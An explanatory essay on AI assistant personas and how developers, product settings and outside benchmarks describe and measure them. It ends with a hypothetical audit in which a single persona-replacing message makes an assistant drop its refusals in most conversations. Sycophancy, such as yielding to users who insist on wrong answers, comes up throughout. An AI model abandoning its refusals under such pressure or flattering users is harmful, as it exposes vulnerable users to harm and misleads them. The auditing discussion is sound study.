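The experiment is a limited test of basins for two reasons. The software's own system prompt remained after Paul's description was gone and may have pushed the model towards being Claude. Fraile Navarro also measured names and self-reference, but not values or willingness to do harm, so the Assistant may have been playing Paul throughout.

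A proper test could use a set of user messages that pull a model away from the Assistant by known amounts. Researchers would send increasingly strong messages, stopping at a different strength in each conversation, and then gradually weaker ones until the messages were neutral again. At every step they would record the model's position on the axis, its opinions, what it calls itself and whether it refuses harmful requests. They would compare the results with conversations of the same length that contained only neutral messages.

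They would also need to separate the model's persona from the record of the conversation. One way is to keep the user's messages but replace the model's replies with ones the default assistant wrote. Another is Beckmann and Butlin's edit, which changes the stored activations without changing the text. If the model returned to the Assistant persona after either change, its own earlier behaviour must have been keeping it in the other persona.

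If personas are basins, the model should return to the Assistant when the pressure stayed below some strength and remain in the new persona when it went higher, with its opinions, name and refusals all changing at about the same strength. On a trait account, the model should return along the same path it left by, perhaps with a delay as older messages lose their influence. If the situational view is right, the result should depend on what the neutral messages ask, so a model that still sounded like Aura when asked about its feelings would be the Assistant again when asked to fix a spreadsheet.

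## How deployed assistants are described and measured

Someone choosing an assistant for a school or helpline has to rely on what the developer has written about its character, what the product's settings do, and how outside testers score it, because they can't edit its activations or test whether it recovers its default persona after a crisis. Developers mostly describe characters and rules, product menus offer named personalities, and testers mostly publish trait scores.

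### A written character and a set of rules

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution describes at length who Claude should be. Anthropic hopes Claude will have traits such as curiosity, warmth and directness, and explains the reasons for most of what it asks. Anthropic prefers good judgement to strict rules, apart from a short list of things Claude must never do. It also wants Claude to adapt its tone to the setting while keeping the same values.

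An auditor could test that last aim by checking whether Claude's honesty and refusals vary much less across situations than its humour and warmth do. A single "consistency" score covering all four could make a well-behaved assistant look erratic.

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, relies more on rules. Developers and users can't override some of these, but they can change others that are only defaults, including much of the assistant's tone. Many are if-then rules, such as those for what to do if a user's request conflicts with a developer's instructions. They are rather like the profiles that Mischel and Shoda drew up for children at camp, except that OpenAI prescribes behaviour instead of recording it.

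Rules are easier to audit than a written character, because a tester can set up the situation and see what the model does. A written character gives more guidance in unforeseen situations, but two readers can disagree about what a warm, direct assistant should say to someone with a hopeless business plan. Anthropic and OpenAI differ in emphasis, since Anthropic also sets some absolute limits and OpenAI also describes attitudes, such as a dislike of flattery.

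In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where model specifications give no clear guidance. They generated scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate values, such as business effectiveness and social fairness, and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They then scored how strongly each reply favoured each value. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. They tended to prioritise different values: ethical responsibility for Claude models, emotional depth for Gemini models, and efficiency for OpenAI's models and Grok.

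When models disagreed strongly, the written guidance also tended to have a problem, such as two principles that contradict each other or one that can be read in several ways. This fits the suggestion that an assistant's character is least predictable where training has left it unspecified.

The scenarios exaggerate how much assistants differ in ordinary use, because the researchers were looking for disagreement. When Taubenfeld and colleagues asked for advice on more everyday dilemmas, models from different families mostly agreed. A buyer who reads that one assistant favours efficiency and another emotional depth will probably notice the difference only in hard cases.

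### ChatGPT's menu and its settings

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was colder. OpenAI has since given users more control over the assistant's manner, using both discrete types and continuous traits to describe it.

ChatGPT users pick a named personality under "Base style and tone". According to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, OpenAI added Professional, Candid and Quirky to this menu with GPT-5.1. About a month later, in December 2025, it introduced characteristics that users could each set to more, less or default: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji.

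OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* covers warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji use. OpenAI says the settings change the assistant's "vibe" but not its capabilities, and that they work alongside the chosen personality, custom instructions and saved memories. Each of these four characteristics has three settings, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations for every named personality.

We can infer little about the underlying model from the fact that the menu looks like a list of types and the characteristics look like traits. OpenAI could store "Friendly" as warmth 8, enthusiasm 6 and emoji 4, and "Professional" as 4, 3 and 0 (the numbers are invented). The menu would then offer a few named points on continuous scales. Alternatively, choosing "more" warmth could swap in a separately written character, and the apparent scale would then have only three positions.

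OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* recommends that developers define an agent's personality in the prompt instructions, and compares this to ChatGPT's presets. Such instructions can name a character, set the levels of several traits, or both, so the advice is compatible with both discrete types and continuous traits.

In TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, a reviewer who spent a weekend with the settings found that they changed ChatGPT at once. It sounded like someone from human resources under some settings and like an overly dramatic friend under others. This is one person's impression, and it covers only ChatGPT's manner. A user who makes ChatGPT warmer has no reason to assume that it will also become more honest or careful, and it would be worth checking whether it becomes more flattering.

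OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* also describes cases where a chosen personality doesn't show. For example, when a user who has selected Friendly asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs, ChatGPT supplies the code without Friendly's usual conversational style. An instruction during the conversation or a saved memory that the user prefers serious replies can also weaken or override the personality.

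The named personality is therefore partly an if-then profile by design. A tester who tried Friendly only on programming tasks might conclude that the setting did nothing, and two people who both chose it could get noticeably different behaviour because ChatGPT had stored different memories about them. Reports of scores for "ChatGPT" need to include the settings, memories and instructions in use.

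### Outside tests

Independent testers also combine types and traits. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) covers eighteen models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. A powerful language model judged their replies against detailed rubrics. The researchers summarised each model's communication style with an analogue of the Myers–Briggs types and also assessed traits such as sycophancy. They concluded that the models had become fairly similar in core reasoning but differed more in interactive traits.

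A four-letter personality code is easy to remember, which suits a headline or a product page. Someone deciding whether to let an assistant review staff proposals would learn more from its sycophancy score.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) instead uses AI annotators to compare two replies and judge which shows more of a given trait. If both replies answer the same prompt, any effect the prompt has on every model cancels out, so an assistant won't score as gloomy just because testers asked it about funerals.

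The scores are only relative, so if every developer released a more flattering model in the same month, none of the models would appear to have changed. Including a fixed set of old replies in every round of comparisons would reveal the shift.

The same toolkit can analyse the human judgements that developers use in training. People choose between two replies, and the toolkit measures which traits their choices encourage. A developer could use it to check whether its raters reward flattery before training a model on their choices. The researchers have also released the annotations, so others can sort them by topic and check whether a trait difference holds for both code and personal advice.

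AA-PersonalityBench, new in late 2026, is a more ambitious attempt at a standard trait profile. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, lists it in its catalogue *AI Model Evaluations* and presents it as a measure of how models communicate, regardless of whether they are correct. It scores 30 judged personality traits, combines them into 8 indexes, and adds 21 measured communication characteristics.

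Combining traits makes a profile easier to read but loses information. Suppose an index called "friendliness" is the average of empathy and flattery. An assistant that scores 8 for empathy and 2 for flattery gets a 5, and so does one that scores 5 for both, although most people would prefer the first. An index is safe to use on its own only if its component traits rise and fall together across assistants; otherwise, the buyer needs the 30 separate scores.

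Whether such scores hold in new situations depends more on the variety of the prompts than on their number. Suppose a benchmark covers k situations with n replies in each. The likely error in an assistant's average, as an estimate of its average over all situations of that general sort, is

error = √(S²/k + C²/(k × n))

where S is how much the assistant's score varies between situations and C is how much it varies by chance within one. Take S = 2 and C = 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. With 4 situations and 250 replies in each, the error is about 1.0. With 40 situations and 25 replies in each, it is about 0.32, although both designs use 1,000 replies. Adding more replies to the same four situations would hardly help.

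A comparison between two assistants on the same prompts is more accurate than this, because anything a situation does to both of them cancels.

Artificial Analysis keeps the dataset private, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test but also harder for outsiders to check which situations it covers. The company could settle much of the doubt by publishing each assistant's scores separately for a few kinds of request, and again under two or three system prompts. If the assistants ranked in roughly the same order each time, buyers could rely on the overall score.

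### Questionnaires, languages and judges

Many outside comparisons still ask assistants to describe themselves, even though self-reports often fail to predict behaviour and can change with the language used. According to Digital Trends' *New study finds chatbots exhibit different personality traits across languages*, researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave five chatbots a Big Five questionnaire in English and Mandarin and found differences between the two. They couldn't tell whether the cause was the language itself, the training data, the models' design or how the models understood the translated statements.

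Anthropic has also observed, in real conversations, that Claude behaves differently in different languages. It doesn't yet know whether this is a flaw or a reasonable adaptation to different cultures. A trait profile measured in English is therefore at best a starting point for a company that serves customers in six languages.

The choice of judge also matters. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (2026) describes a study in which Körner, Osterholz and Egloff compared seven language models with 70 people. Each model answered questionnaires and open-ended questions in German ten times, on topics such as its hopes for the future and its behaviour under stress. The models' profiles were fairly stable across the repetitions. They presented themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did.

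Ten people and six chatbots then rated the personality in the resulting 140 texts. The human raters tended to score the models' texts higher than the human-written ones on every trait, most of all emotional stability. The chatbots tended to rate the human authors higher on openness and self-esteem than the human raters did. If a benchmark uses a single judge, that judge's rating habits will affect its scores. A judge that overrates every assistant equally won't change their order, but one that overrates long or technical replies will favour the assistants that write them.

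The Mainz results are weak evidence about current products. None of the seven models is newer than 2025, and some, such as ChatGPT-3.5 and Orca 2, are several years old. The ten runs of each model show how repeatable its answers are, but the 70 runs are not independent cases. The finding about judges is more likely to remain true, because it concerns how people and models read a text as well as how the models wrote it.

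### How much personality users want

Most of these tests measure what an assistant does but not which level of a trait is best. Rahman and Desai, at Northeastern University, studied that question in an experiment for CHI 2026, a conference on human–computer interaction. The news site Infobae reports that 150 people spent ten minutes planning a trip to New York with a version of ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version with low, medium or high expression of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability.

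When someone asked about culture in Manhattan, the low version listed options such as a Broadway show. The medium version added some context and a measured invitation to go further, while the high version exclaimed about a "cultural playground". People rated the medium version above the low one for intelligence, enjoyment, human likeness, trust, likeability and willingness to adopt it, and above the high one for intelligence and likeability. Desai suspects the high version seemed to be trying too hard to be human.

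Offering only two characters, one plain and one effusive, would have left out the version people liked best. This is a good practical reason to give designers scales, whatever the structure of the model.

The experiment can't show which trait made the difference, because all five changed together. It also covered only ten minutes of holiday planning, and someone grieving or fixing a server might well want a different level of these traits.

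People also rated a chatbot higher on enjoyment, intelligence and trust when its personality resembled their own. This could partly explain the preference for the medium version. Most people score near the middle on most traits, so a medium chatbot would resemble more of them than either extreme would. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing whether very extraverted participants still preferred the medium version.

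Desai's team also examined widely used models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's V3, and found that many expressed a high level of personality by default. Those models are now old, and the comparison would be worth repeating because a developer could be giving users more personality than they want.

### A worked profile

A useful profile of an assistant needs more than its average trait scores. In a hypothetical test, testers examine one version of an assistant in English, with its default settings and no saved memories. They score its replies from 0 to 10 for warmth, candour and caution in four situations.

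| Situation | Warmth | Candour | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants help with code | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| The user is in distress | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| The user disputes a correct answer | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| The user asks a medical question | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The averages would help someone choosing between general-purpose assistants. They show a fairly warm assistant with moderate candour and caution. But because candour and caution both average 6, the averages hide that its candour is much less reliable than its caution.

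The spread in scores shows that the assistant's frankness varies by situation. It is frank about code and medicine but gives way when a user insists on a wrong answer, where it scores 3. That score matters more to a teacher, whose pupils often insist on wrong answers, than to a programmer who mostly asks for new code and might never notice the problem.

The testers then put the assistant under three kinds of pressure, with 200 conversations for each. They counted it as having left its default persona if, by the last turn, it gave itself another name, claimed to be human, or complied with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

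| Pressure | Left the default persona | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 turns of coding | 0 | 0% | 0–2% |
| 15 turns of emotional disclosure | 12 | 6% | 3–10% |
| One message designed to replace the persona | 130 | 65% | 58–71% |

Trait scores can easily miss the 6%. Suppose that the assistant's caution in distressed conversations is 8 while it keeps its persona and 1 after it leaves. The average is

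0.94 × 8 + 0.06 × 1 = 7.58

which still rounds to 8. Yet a companion app with 10,000 such conversations a day should expect about 600 departures. Its auditor needs the pressure table, and needs the kind of pressure stated beside each rate. A single figure for "stability" could be anything from 0% to 65%, depending on which test the developer chose to report.

The pressure table misses cases where the assistant abandons a correct answer because a user objects. The assistant keeps its name and its refusals in these cases, so the testers record no departure. An auditor who looked only at departures would pass an assistant that regularly tells people they are right when they are wrong. The table also does not show what the assistant turns into when it departs from its persona, so the auditor should read the 12 conversations.

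The rate depends on where the testers draw the line, and moving the line can show how many conversations end partway. Suppose they measure each conversation's final distance from the default persona on a scale from 0 to 100, and the 12 departures are those above 50. If lowering the line to 30 adds only one more conversation, few end between 30 and 50, and the operator should look for whatever sets off the change. If it adds 40 more, many conversations end partway, and an operator who tracks the distance during a conversation has a better chance of stepping in early.
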